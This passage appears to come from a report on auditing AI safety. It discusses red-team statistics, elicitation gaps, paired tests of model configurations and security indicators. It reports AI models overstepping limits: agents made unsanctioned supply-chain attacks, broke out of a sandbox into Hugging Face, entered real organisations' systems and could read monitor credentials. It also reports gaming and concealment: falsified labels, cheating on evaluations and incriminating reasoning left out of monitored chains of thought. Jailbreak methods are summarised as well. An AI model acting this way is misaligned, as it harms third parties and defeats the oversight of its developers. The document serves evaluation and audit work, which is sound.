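If the teams find 20 and 15 flaws, with 10 in common, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together they have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different flaws, so about 5 remain unseen. The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. The usual standard error is about 3.4, so there could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about eleven unseen flaws.

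The larger problem is that red teams often share methods. Suppose the system has 60 flaws, but neither team can find 30 of them because both use the same kind of attack. Of the other 30, the first team finds two thirds and the second finds half, independently. They will again find about 20 and 15 flaws, with 10 in common, and the formula will again estimate a total of 30. That implies about 5 unseen flaws, when there are actually about 35.

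In general, if *a* and *b* are the two teams' chances of finding a particular flaw, the formula gives roughly

*N* × (average of *a*) × (average of *b*) / (average of *ab*).

When the same flaws are easy for both teams, the average of *ab* is larger than the product of the two averages, and the estimate is too low. In the example, the averages are 1/3 and 1/4, which multiply to 1/12, while the average of *ab* is 1/6, so the estimate is half the true number.

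Teams that divide the work cause the opposite error. If one tests in English and the other in Hindi, their findings may overlap little even when together they have found nearly every flaw, and the estimate will be far too high. The teams must also agree on when two findings are the same flaw. If they list every wording of an attack separately, fewer findings will match and the estimate will rise. The method also counts trivial and disastrous flaws equally, so the five unseen flaws could be the worst of the 30.

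*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) shows the benefit of combining different auditors. Five AI models looked for errors in BIXBench, a benchmark with 24 known errors. The best model found 13. Together the five found 20, and each found at least one that the others missed. The audit of 50 tasks cost less than $15. None of the models found the remaining four errors, and the overlap between the models' lists may reveal little about errors of that kind. Because the total is known, researchers could use such a set to check how far capture-recapture underestimates it before they rely on the method for a system whose flaws are unknown.

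### The elicitation gap

A red team can also find the right weakness but underestimate it. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a system did in a test and what a realistic user could get it to do with their best effort. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists common causes, such as testers giving a model less computing power, fewer attempts or poorer tools than people will give it after release. The test then understates the model's capability and perhaps the danger.

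Nobody knows the best possible result, so testers can measure only a minimum for the gap between their result and the best one. They do this by improving their methods and seeing how much the score rises. In the hijacking tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tailored attacks raised the success rate from 11% to 81%, so the gap for the original attacks was at least 70 percentage points.

AuditBench allows a more controlled comparison, in which the ability being tested is the investigating agent's. Agents that could ask a target model to continue plain text did no better than agents with chat alone, largely because they never used the option in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When a helper model wrote the inputs for them, success rose from about 35% to 58.0%. Neither the target models nor the investigating model changed, so a test with the simpler tool would have understated the agent's ability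 by about 23 percentage points. Some of the gain may come from extra computing, because the 25,000-token limit didn't count the tools' output.

A score at one token budget can't show how large the gap is. Plotting the score against the number of tokens would help. If a model solves 20% of tasks with a million tokens, 30% with ten million and 40% with a hundred million, the score depends on where the testers stopped, and a user with a bigger budget should expect to exceed it. If the score stays at 40% from ten million tokens on, more tokens probably won't help, though better tools still might.

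### What developers disclose

Outsiders can judge these matters only if developers describe their tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It has 28 criteria in six categories: the threat, the construction and grading of the test, elicitation, the model's performance, human or other baselines, and the interpretation of results. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

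*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied 23 criteria to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each of 16 criteria was partly or fully met by at least one report for at least one test, and eight of those were fully met at least once. None of the reports met the other seven. The reports gave no example questions from the benchmarks, no full account of elicitation, and no concrete statement of which results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

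The figure of 16 combines the best parts of all three reports, and no single test came close to it. The best-documented test in the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly. For Opus 4 the best was 11 of 23, and for Gemini it was 5 of 19.

OpenAI's report on o3 omitted how much the format of a virology test mattered, so readers who didn't already know this would have missed a real increase in capability. The report gave the same score of 59% for o3 and its predecessor o1, which suggests no progress, but OpenAI had used an easier format in which the model picks a single correct answer. When SecureBio, which wrote the test, later required both models to identify all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended format when OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI wasn't ignoring it.

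Reed and colleagues also helped to write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others could reasonably score some criteria differently. Two of them assessed most tests separately before all three discussed the results, and they invited the companies to object. The reports date from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, and may not reflect what developers disclose now.

A high STREAM score wouldn't prove that a test was good. McCaslin and colleagues say the standard covers the quality of reporting, and a developer could describe a weak test thoroughly. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a newer project that collects published results and scores how complete the reporting is, warns that developers may present high completeness scores as evidence of rigorous testing.

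STREAM also leaves out red teaming. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), red-teaming exercises typically end when harmful content appears, and the reports rarely compare that content with what a motivated person could have done with ordinary tools such as a web search. Without that baseline, a reader can't tell whether the red team found real uplift or only got the model to repeat easily found information.

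### Whether more hours make a better red team

More searching usually helps, up to a point. Anthropic's success rate tripled when it ran many agents instead of one. But time spent searching is a poor way to compare different teams. In AuditBench, every agent had the same token limit, and detection still varied from 22.3% to 58.0% depending on the tools. In the sabotage experiment, two hours of expert reading found two saboteurs that the automated summary of 2,100 conversations had missed.

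A simple model shows why extra hours eventually stop helping. Let *c* be the share of flaws that a team's methods can find at all, and suppose the team has a constant chance per hour, λ, of finding each of these. After *t* hours, the expected share of all flaws found is

*c*(1 − e^(−λ*t*)).

If *c* is 60% and the team finds half of the remaining reachable flaws every ten hours, it finds 30% of all flaws in ten hours, 45% in twenty and 56% in forty. Another forty hours would bring the total to just under 60%. If a second team spent those forty hours instead, and its methods could reach an independently chosen 60% of the flaws, the two teams together would find about 81%. If both teams used the same methods, the second would add no more than another forty hours from the first.

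The numbers in this example are invented, and none of the experiments above varied only the time spent. Researchers could test the effect of time with little compute by running the same agents on the AuditBench models with limits of, say, 5,000, 25,000 and 125,000 tokens, and reporting the detection rate and the number of false alarms at each limit.

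## Comparing configurations of the same model

A company that uses an AI model may want to know whether the model becomes riskier when an engineer rewrites its system prompt, gives it a web browser or replaces it with a compressed copy that costs less to run. Testing this should be easier than comparing two developers' models, because a single tester can hold everything else fixed. The main difficulty is that the effect of one setting often depends on the others.

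### What each setting can do

The wording of the instructions can greatly change how the same model behaves. AISI put GPT-6 Astra through simulated cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to OpenAI, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly.

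Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found a similar effect where misbehaviour was already rare. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would do, it did so in none of 20,000 runs, compared with about 34 expected at the original rate.

The same instruction may help one model and not another. OpenAI's confirmation policy reduced the share of workplace tests in which GPT-5.6 Sol leaked data from 14.1% to 8.8%, but Astra's rate was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it.

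Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful prompts to a model at different temperatures and found that the average success rate on a single attempt stayed mostly flat, except at the highest temperatures. The success rates of individual prompts changed much more. At low temperatures a prompt tends to work nearly always or nearly never, while at higher ones many prompts work some of the time, which helps an attacker who keeps trying. A tester who measured only the single-attempt average would miss this effect.

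Reasoning effort determines how much a model works through a problem before answering, and also affects how far testers can trust the result. In Apollo's tests, Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest effort and 50.6% at the highest. If misbehaviour falls when a tester raises the effort, the model may be reasoning better about what it should do, or it may be recognising the test more often. Apollo, which had only three days for testing, concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence either way.

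In the best-known language experiment, *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) translated the 520 AdvBench requests into other languages. The attack worked on fewer than 1% of the requests in English and 53% in Zulu. Trying several less common languages raised the success rate to 79%, though that figure allows more attempts than the English one. A service that operates in Zulu still needs to be tested in Zulu, even though newer models have probably narrowed the gap.

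Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new data, can remove protections even when nobody intends it to. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, and its rate of harmful responses rose from about 2% to 89%. Training it on ordinary, harmless instructions raised the rate by about 26 percentage points. More recently, AISI examined open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered hazardous data out of the training set. It found that the filtering worked but might not withstand fine-tuning.

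Quantisation stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong et al., 2024) compared compressed models with their originals on several aspects of trustworthiness. Models with 4 bits per weight largely kept the original's trustworthiness, while 3 bits could significantly reduce it. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta et al., 2024) found that a compressed model can keep almost the same accuracy while many of its answers change, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. These results concern capability, but an unchanged refusal rate could similarly hide changes in which prompts the model refuses.

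Evidence on agent tooling often comes from comparisons that change several settings at once. For example, the attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 that never worked in a constrained coding environment often worked in a graphical interface with extended reasoning. Since the interface and the reasoning changed together, nobody can tell from those results which change made the model easier to attack.

### How far the set-up can move a score

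The clearest evidence on tooling comes from capability tests. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and determines what it can remember and do. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which an AI agent must work out the rules by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% under the organisation's Standard harness, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. Astra scored 99.9% under the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

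Those two scores also differ in reasoning effort, because each is the best result for its harness. At maximum effort in both harnesses, Astra scored 62.7% and 98.6%, so the harness accounts for about 36 points. Raising the effort from low to maximum added 45 points under the Standard harness but less than one point under the Provider Adapter. An auditor measuring the effect of reasoning effort therefore needs to specify the harness.

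The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a mismatched comparison spread. Many reports, including the outlet's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, which produced Sol's score, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement. In July, OpenAI had already shown how much the harness affected Sol's score in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

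Scoring rules can change a result just as much. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, its estimate for Sol was 11.3 hours when it counted runs in which the model cheated as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Leaving them out makes the estimate too high if a model cheats mainly on tasks it can't otherwise do, because the remaining tasks are the easier ones.

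Like the ARC scores, METR's figures measure capability, so they don't show that one set-up is safer than another. But safety tests of agents need the same kind of scoring decision. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and it reads the transcripts by hand before publishing scores.

The time limit can also change a ranking. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both broke into in every completed run. The median run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. With a 24-hour limit, GPT-6 Astra would have failed in at least half of those runs, while GPT-6.2 Astra would still have succeeded in at least half of its own.

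### Same prompts, one change

To isolate the effect of a setting, a tester can run the same prompts twice and change only that setting. This is a paired design. Suppose that a company tries a stricter system prompt on 500 harmful requests and gets these results:

| | New prompt: harmful | New prompt: safe |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Old prompt: harmful** | 20 | 15 |
| **Old prompt: safe** | 4 | 461 |

The failure rate fell from 7.0% (35 of 500) to 4.8% (24 of 500). If the company treated these as results from two unrelated sets of requests, the 95% interval for the improvement would run from −0.7 to 5.1 percentage points, so the new prompt might have made no difference.

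The paired analysis uses the 19 requests whose result flipped. The other 481 came out the same way under both prompts, so they show no difference between them. If *b* requests flip from harmful to safe and *c* flip the other way, out of *n*, the improvement is (*b* − *c*)/*n* and its standard error is

√[*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*] / *n*.

Here that gives an improvement of 2.2 points, with an interval of about 0.5 to 3.9. McNemar's test provides an exact check. If the prompts were equally safe, each flip would be as likely to go one way as the other, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 4 would occur about 2% of the time. Analyzed as pairs, the same 1,000 responses that were inconclusive as separate samples support a real improvement.

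The company should still read the four requests whose responses became harmful. If they are requests for help with a poison, and the fifteen improvements concern rude jokes, the new prompt may be worse despite its lower failure rate.

Some requests will flip even if nothing changes, because the model's output is partly random. Running the old prompt twice shows how many flip by chance. If 17 requests flip between two identical runs, most of the 19 flips in the table are probably noise, although the uneven split would still be evidence of an improvement. Sampling several responses to each request under each prompt would show which requests the new prompt affected.

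In a paired comparison, OpenAI had Astra and Sol continue the same conversations from 54,218 of its own staff's coding tasks. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. The evidence for a difference is weakest if each flag came from a different task, which would mean the models' results differed on 107 tasks. Even then, chance would produce a split as uneven as 73 to 34 less than once in a thousand times.

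Pairing can't remove an error that affects one side more than the other, though. The monitor judged misbehaviour by reading the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning), and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Some of the fall from 73 to 34 could therefore be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. Astra also showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model voiced such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This makes evaluation awareness a less likely explanation for the fall, but doesn't address the possibility that Astra left incriminating reasoning out of its chain of thought.

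### What one safeguard adds

A removal test applies the paired design to a safeguard. The tester runs the same attacks with the safeguard on and off, and the difference in success rate is the protection the safeguard adds in that configuration. If attacks succeed 12% of the time without a filter and 3% with it, the filter lowers the success rate by 9 percentage points, or three quarters.

How much a filter adds depends on which other filters are running. Suppose two filters screen the same harmful requests and each misses 10%. If they miss entirely different requests, none get through both. If they miss the same ones, 10% get through, and the second filter adds nothing. If their errors are independent, 1% get through (10% of 10%). Developers who multiply their filters' miss rates assume that the errors are independent.

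For miss rates *a* and *b* and a correlation of ρ between the misses, the share that gets through both filters is

*ab* + ρ√[*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)].

When *a* and *b* are both 10%, this equals 1% + 9% × ρ. A correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%, more than five times the 1% for independent filters. Some correlation is likely if the developer trained both filters on the same examples or built them from the same model, since both may then fail on the same unusual phrasing.

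When two filters block mostly the same requests, removing one at a time can make each look almost useless. For example, 8% of requests might get through with both filters on, 10% with either one alone, and 100% with neither. The tester needs to run all four configurations: no filter, each filter alone, and both together. Ten safeguards would have 1,024 combinations, so testers have to choose which to run, and pairs that are likely to share weaknesses are a good place to start.

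Even an accurately measured overlap between two filters applies only to the attacks in the test, because an attacker who adapts will look for requests that pass both.

### What AISI's test says about the public Astra

AISI's September 2026 test of Astra is a hard case because it covers only the "off" half of a removal test. AISI turned off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block dangerous cyber activity, to see what the model would attempt without them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that other language models simulated the whole environment, so nothing real was at risk. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on.

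Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the pre-release version of Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. OpenAI's card gives a count of 60 out of 499 runs, or 12%, so that count must cover different runs or a different outcome from the 29.2%.

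The results support the claim that Astra, without its classifiers, attacks out-of-scope targets more often than its predecessors in scenarios like these. They also show that the public product relies on more than the model's own restraint to prevent such attacks. The 29.2% attack rate can't be assumed to hold for the public Astra on similar tasks, because AISI didn't measure the rate with classifiers on in this test. That rate could be close to zero if the classifiers work as designed.

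Even the ranking might not hold for the public products. If classifiers stopped 95% of Astra's attacks and 50% of Sol's, their attack success rates would be about 1.5% and 3.2%, and Astra would look safer. The 95% and 50% figures are invented, but the test doesn't rule them out.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and the simulated user automatically replied that it should use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. A real user who answered "no" might have prevented some of Astra's attacks, but not Sol's.

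AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation. Astra often raised the possibility that its environment was simulated, and a model that attacks only when it correctly recognizes a simulation would be much less worrying. But agents have also acted outside their authorized scope on the real internet. In an earlier exercise, AISI ran seven models with live internet access. OpenAI says that AISI identified 19 such events, two involving Sol, although the instructions had named the networks the agents could attack. This makes it harder to dismiss the simulated attacks as something agents would do only in a simulation, but the classifiers were off in that exercise too.

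The two models rank in the opposite order on OpenAI's own test of whether models stay within scope. OpenAI gave them extremely difficult hacking problems and planted a second, forbidden target nearby. At maximum reasoning effort and without production safeguards, Sol made a substantial attack on the forbidden target 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI cites 48% and 0% for what appears to be the same test on its launch page, where it calls Astra its most aligned model.

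Both rankings can be correct, because attacking a planted server next to the task is different from slipping bad code into a project on the internet. OpenAI built its test after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and says it didn't create training environments to target the test. Its training did penalise unauthorised actions elsewhere, which may have taught Astra to avoid one kind of trespass better than another. Neither test alone is enough for an auditor to conclude that a model stays within its authorised scope in general.

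### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" rule

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) includes a formal version of this comparison. The code is a voluntary way for developers of the most capable models to show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer that signs it can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk, and may then not need an independent external evaluation of that risk.

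The reference must be a model that was on the market before the Code, or one that has been through the Code's full risk assessment and was found acceptable. The developer must also know the reference well and have no other good reason to doubt its safety. The new model must then meet three main conditions. The developer must foresee no materially different way for it to cause the harm in question. None of its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks may be more than negligibly higher than the reference's. There must be no known differences, such as in safeguards or tools, that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk. The Code also calls for a safety margin to cover uncertainty.

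These conditions work well for a model that is a reduced version of its reference. If a developer releases a smaller model that has the same safeguards, tools and users as the reference but scores lower on every test of hazardous knowledge, regulators would learn little from repeating the whole assessment.

They are much weaker when the developer changes the configuration. As the ARC results suggest, two models could score the same on a lightweight benchmark under a basic harness but differ widely under the harness customers use. Fine-tuning could remove refusals while leaving benchmark scores almost unchanged. The condition on known differences is meant to cover such cases, but it depends on what the developer knows and can foresee. A developer that hasn't tested the new configuration may honestly report no known difference.

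Equal scores are weak evidence of equal risk when the benchmark is small. If two models each answer half of 200 questions correctly, and the auditor has only the totals, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +10 points. The developer should have to show that the top of this interval is below a margin it set in advance. A paired analysis would usually narrow the interval. The auditor should also keep comparing against the original reference, because ten "negligible" increases of 2 points each would add up to 20 points.

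The rule would be enough for most configuration changes if it also required a paired safety test in the configuration that users will get, with a margin for each serious kind of harm. As it stands, a developer can meet the benchmark condition without measuring whether the new model's safeguards work as well as the old one's.

### The record an auditor needs

To repeat a comparison or judge whether it was fair, an auditor needs at least the following for each configuration:

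- **Model:** the exact version and date, the precision of the weights and any fine-tuning. OpenAI warns that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched.
- **Instructions:** the full system prompt and task prompt, including the wording of any limits on scope, and the languages tested.
- **Generation settings:** temperature, reasoning effort, and limits on time and tokens.
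- **Harness:** the tools, memory and internet access, and any automated replies that stand in for a user.
- **Safeguards:** which ones were on, their versions and thresholds, and the access tier.
- **Scoring:** the grader, the number of attempts, and the treatment of cheating, refusals and crashed runs.
- **Known faults:** anything in the test environment that didn't work as planned. In AISI's simulated company network, a misconfigured router let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.
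- **Individual results:** the outcome for every prompt and every run, with matching labels across configurations.

Developers may have good reasons to keep some of this from the public, since a list of filter thresholds would help attackers, but they can give it to an auditor in confidence. The individual results are most worth insisting on, because without them the company in the worked example could report only 7.0% and 4.8%, and nobody could check which requests had become harmful.

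## Indicators for security controls

For a security control, such as the encryption of model weights or an AI agent's sandbox, an auditor can check whether it exists, test how well it performs, or count the incidents that happen despite it. These give presence, performance and outcome indicators, respectively. A company can have a perfect presence score even if its controls perform poorly and have poor outcomes.

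Suppose a company installs intrusion alarms on all 400 of its servers, so its presence indicator is 100%. It then pays a team to simulate 20 intrusions aimed at stealing model weights. The alarms go off in 18 of them, but staff rarely check alarms overnight and stop only three intrusions before the data has left. The share of simulated intrusions stopped is 15%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 38%. In the same year, real intruders get in twice, or once per 200 server-years.

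Performance indicators often measure time. The time to detect runs from the start of an intrusion until someone notices it, and the time to contain runs from detection until the intruder can do no more harm. An outcome indicator divides the number of incidents by exposure, such as server-years or test runs, because a company with more servers will usually have more incidents.

People care about outcomes, but serious intrusions are rare and intruders hide. If intrusions happen at random, a year without one is still compatible with an average of three a year, by the rule of three. A count of intrusions also omits those that nobody noticed, so a company could lower its count by switching off its alarms.

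A presence indicator can also hide gaps in where a control runs. Anthropic introduced filters to block help with biological weapons in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on the company's contractor chats for the next eleven months. Anthropic could truthfully have reported having such filters during that whole period.

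### What conventional security learned about measuring itself

NIST's *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (SP 800-55, 2024) similarly distinguishes implementation measures, which correspond to presence, from effectiveness measures, which correspond to performance. It also includes measures of efficiency, such as how quickly a control produces its result, and of impact on the organisation, including costs. The 2008 edition advised organisations to shift attention from implementation to effectiveness as their security programmes matured. An implementation measure such as the percentage of servers with alarms can't show further improvement once it reaches 100%.

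It is hard to show that better security leads to fewer breaches. *SoK: Quantifying Cyber Risk* (Woods and Böhme, 2021) reviewed the research and found that simple comparisons can misleadingly link higher security spending or more software updates to more break-ins. Studies that accounted for threat (how hard attackers try) and exposure (how much there is to attack) found that security helped explain who was compromised, especially when they combined several indicators of security.

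An invented example shows how the reversal can happen. Suppose that a control halves the yearly breach rate, from 20% to 10% at banks and from 2% to 1% at bakeries, and that 800 of 1,000 banks and 200 of 1,000 bakeries use it. The 1,000 firms with the control then have 82 breaches a year, and the 1,000 firms without it have 56. The control appears to raise the breach rate from 5.6% to 8.2% because banks are more attractive targets and so buy more protection.

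Even for a single control, the measured benefit depends on which outcome is measured. Multifactor authentication asks for a second proof of identity besides a password. *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer et al., Microsoft, 2023) estimated that it cut the risk of an account being compromised by 99.2%. In the same year, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared clients' answers to a security questionnaire with their claims and found that companies that used multifactor authentication broadly were only 1.4 times less likely to suffer a successful attack.

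Both figures could be right. If about 30% of successful attacks on companies start with a stolen login, preventing nearly all of those would still leave about 70% of attacks, reducing a company's risk by a factor of about 1.4. The 30% is a guess, but attackers who come in through unpatched software don't need a login.

Marsh McLennan's strongest result was for hardening, which means removing unneeded features and tightening settings. Companies that did it were nearly six times less likely to have an incident. Other good habits probably explain some of that difference, since a company that hardens its systems is likely to patch them too. The companies answered the questionnaires themselves and had a reason to look good to insurers, and small incidents may never have led to a claim.

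Studies like this need many firms and many incidents. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, and few thefts of model weights are publicly known, so nobody can use such studies to estimate which controls prevent these thefts. For now, AI companies and auditors have to rely mainly on performance tests and expert judgement.

### RAND's five levels for model weights

The best-known scale for AI security is based on expert judgement. RAND (2024), a research organisation, set out five security levels (SL1 to SL5) for protecting model weights, each defined by the strongest attackers it should stop.

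| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Rough limit of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state-level organisations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
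| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

To match controls to attackers, RAND's team listed ways of getting at the weights (38, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*). Experts estimated how feasible each would be for each class of attacker. The team then drew up a preliminary benchmark of controls for each level. The SL3 controls, for example, include interfaces that let staff use a model without being able to copy its weights, while the SL5 controls include fully isolated networks and special hardware.

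The levels are ordered categories, so SL4 is stronger than SL2 but not twice as strong. The SL4 attacker's budget is 1,000 times the SL2 attacker's, and each step up the scale multiplies the budget by 10 or 100. These ratios describe the attackers and don't mean that a system at SL4 is 1,000 times less likely to lose its weights. Averaging the levels is also meaningless. A company whose network meets SL4 but whose staff vetting meets only SL2 is not at SL3, because a spy could take a job there. RAND describes the attacker classes as thresholds along a continuum, so companies just above and just below a threshold may be almost equally secure.

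A company claims a level largely by showing that it has the listed controls, so the level is not a direct indicator of performance, even though it is defined by the attackers a system should withstand. The link between controls and attackers comes from interviews with 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies and government. Most of them commented on only a minority of the attack methods, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on estimates they thought were wrong. The published feasibility scores are rough averages of their views. This is a sensible start, but it doesn't show how often a system at SL3 would stop a real crime syndicate.

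One way to test part of the claim uses the size of the weights. RAND notes that frontier models take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice. If the weights occupy *S* bits and the network lets out at most *r* bits a second, copying all of them takes *S*/*r* seconds. If staff need *D* seconds to detect and contain the theft, the thief gets at most the fraction

*Dr*/*S*.

With 2 terabytes of weights and a limit of 10 megabits a second, a full copy takes about 18.5 days. Staff who need 11 days to stop the copying would lose up to 59% of the weights, compared with about 5% if they need one day. A drill could measure this response time, *D*, and an engineer could check the limit, *r*, by trying to exceed it. The calculation assumes that the limit covers every way out. The speaker in a FAR.AI talk, *Security*, said that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware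 and laptops, which a limit on the data centre's network does not cover.

### Who uses the levels, and how anyone would check them

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends security levels based on what a model can do: roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels are a different scale, despite the similar numbers. When Anthropic adopted its third level in May 2025, it said it had put more than 100 security controls in place, which is a presence indicator.

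The March 2025 draft of the EU's Code of Practice set SL3 as the minimum. The final version instead asks each developer to state a security goal that specifies the attackers it intends to keep out, including insiders and non-state outsiders. Developers can therefore choose different goals, so knowing that two companies both meet theirs doesn't show which is better protected.

RAND has since extended the framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress. These insights are spread across code, messages and people's memories, so they are much harder to contain than weights. RAND calls the extended framework descriptive rather than prescriptive, so it is a way to assess protection, not a certification standard.

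NIST's planned control overlays, which will adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI, are closer to a standard. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, enhancements and guidance. The August 2025 concept paper proposed five overlays, covering generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers.

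Progress has been slow. NIST had aimed to issue the first public draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In January 2026, NIST (2026) circulated an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI, which comes before the public draft, and asked for comments by February 13. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed that outline as the latest document in October 2026. That month, NIST replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in the project's name to comply with an executive order. The overlay for developers would matter most for protecting weights.

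Even finished overlays would mainly support presence indicators. NIST says organisations may use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like, so two organisations that both "follow the NIST overlay" could have very different levels of protection.

### OpenAI's alarms

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests got out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test answers. RAND's security levels would not have revealed this weakness, because they concern the theft of model weights by outsiders and insiders, not escapes by a developer's own agents.

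*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company had tested its sandbox. The agents got past it by combining previously unknown flaws in a supporting service, which a routine check would probably have missed. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' chains of thought. It used them on many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not on the evaluations involved in the incident. The share of high-risk evaluations with a working monitor would have shown this gap in advance, and calculating it requires only a list of those evaluations and whether each has a working monitor.

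OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat generous, because the company used the incident to improve its monitoring of such behaviour. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI had already received several warnings.

The time to detect depends heavily on which events start and stop the clock, as the dates in OpenAI's technical report show:

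| Clock starts | Clock stops | Days |
|---|---|---:|
| Agents reach the internet (May 26) | An internal team sees disallowed internet access | About 0 |
| Agents reach the internet (May 26) | A monitoring tool alerts on-call staff (June 27) | 32 |
| Agents reach the internet (May 26) | OpenAI links its agents to the breach (July 20) | 55 |
| Agents regain internet access (July 8) | A new alert starts an investigation (July 19) | 11 |
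| New alert (July 19) | First containment measures (July 20) | 1 |
| New alert (July 19) | Last related copy of the model shut down (July 29) | 10 |

OpenAI could honestly report a time to detect of 0, 11, 32 or 55 days and a time to contain of 1 or 10 days, depending on which events it chose as the start and end of each measurement. An auditor comparing two companies needs to define those events beforehand.

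The dates also show that the main delay came after people had noticed something. The leaders who handled the incident in early July had not recognized the significance of what the internal team saw in late May. On June 27, the on-call staff investigated, connected the activity to an evaluation, and advised that it didn't need to stop. They would have scored well on an indicator of how quickly staff answer alerts, but a better indicator would be the share of serious violations in drills that lead someone to stop the run. OpenAI has moved in this direction with a new rule that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

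Good alarms can also be vulnerable to attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the cybersecurity monitoring tool's sensors. A drill in which the intruder never tampers with the alarms would overstate how well they work against an intruder who does.

Another warning sign was the number of tasks in the test that OpenAI's models had never solved, which was 198 of 898. Of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board, 93% came from those 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that had been solved before. OpenAI could have identified these apparently impossible tasks before the breach, and they would have suggested which runs to watch, although the number of such tasks isn't a security indicator in the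 usual sense.

### Anthropic's open connection

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a simpler failure. Claude models were told during tests that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left the machines online, and the models got into the systems of three real organisations. The chief executive of the partner, Irregular, co-wrote RAND's report, so even people who know a great deal about security levels need to check whether test machines are connected.

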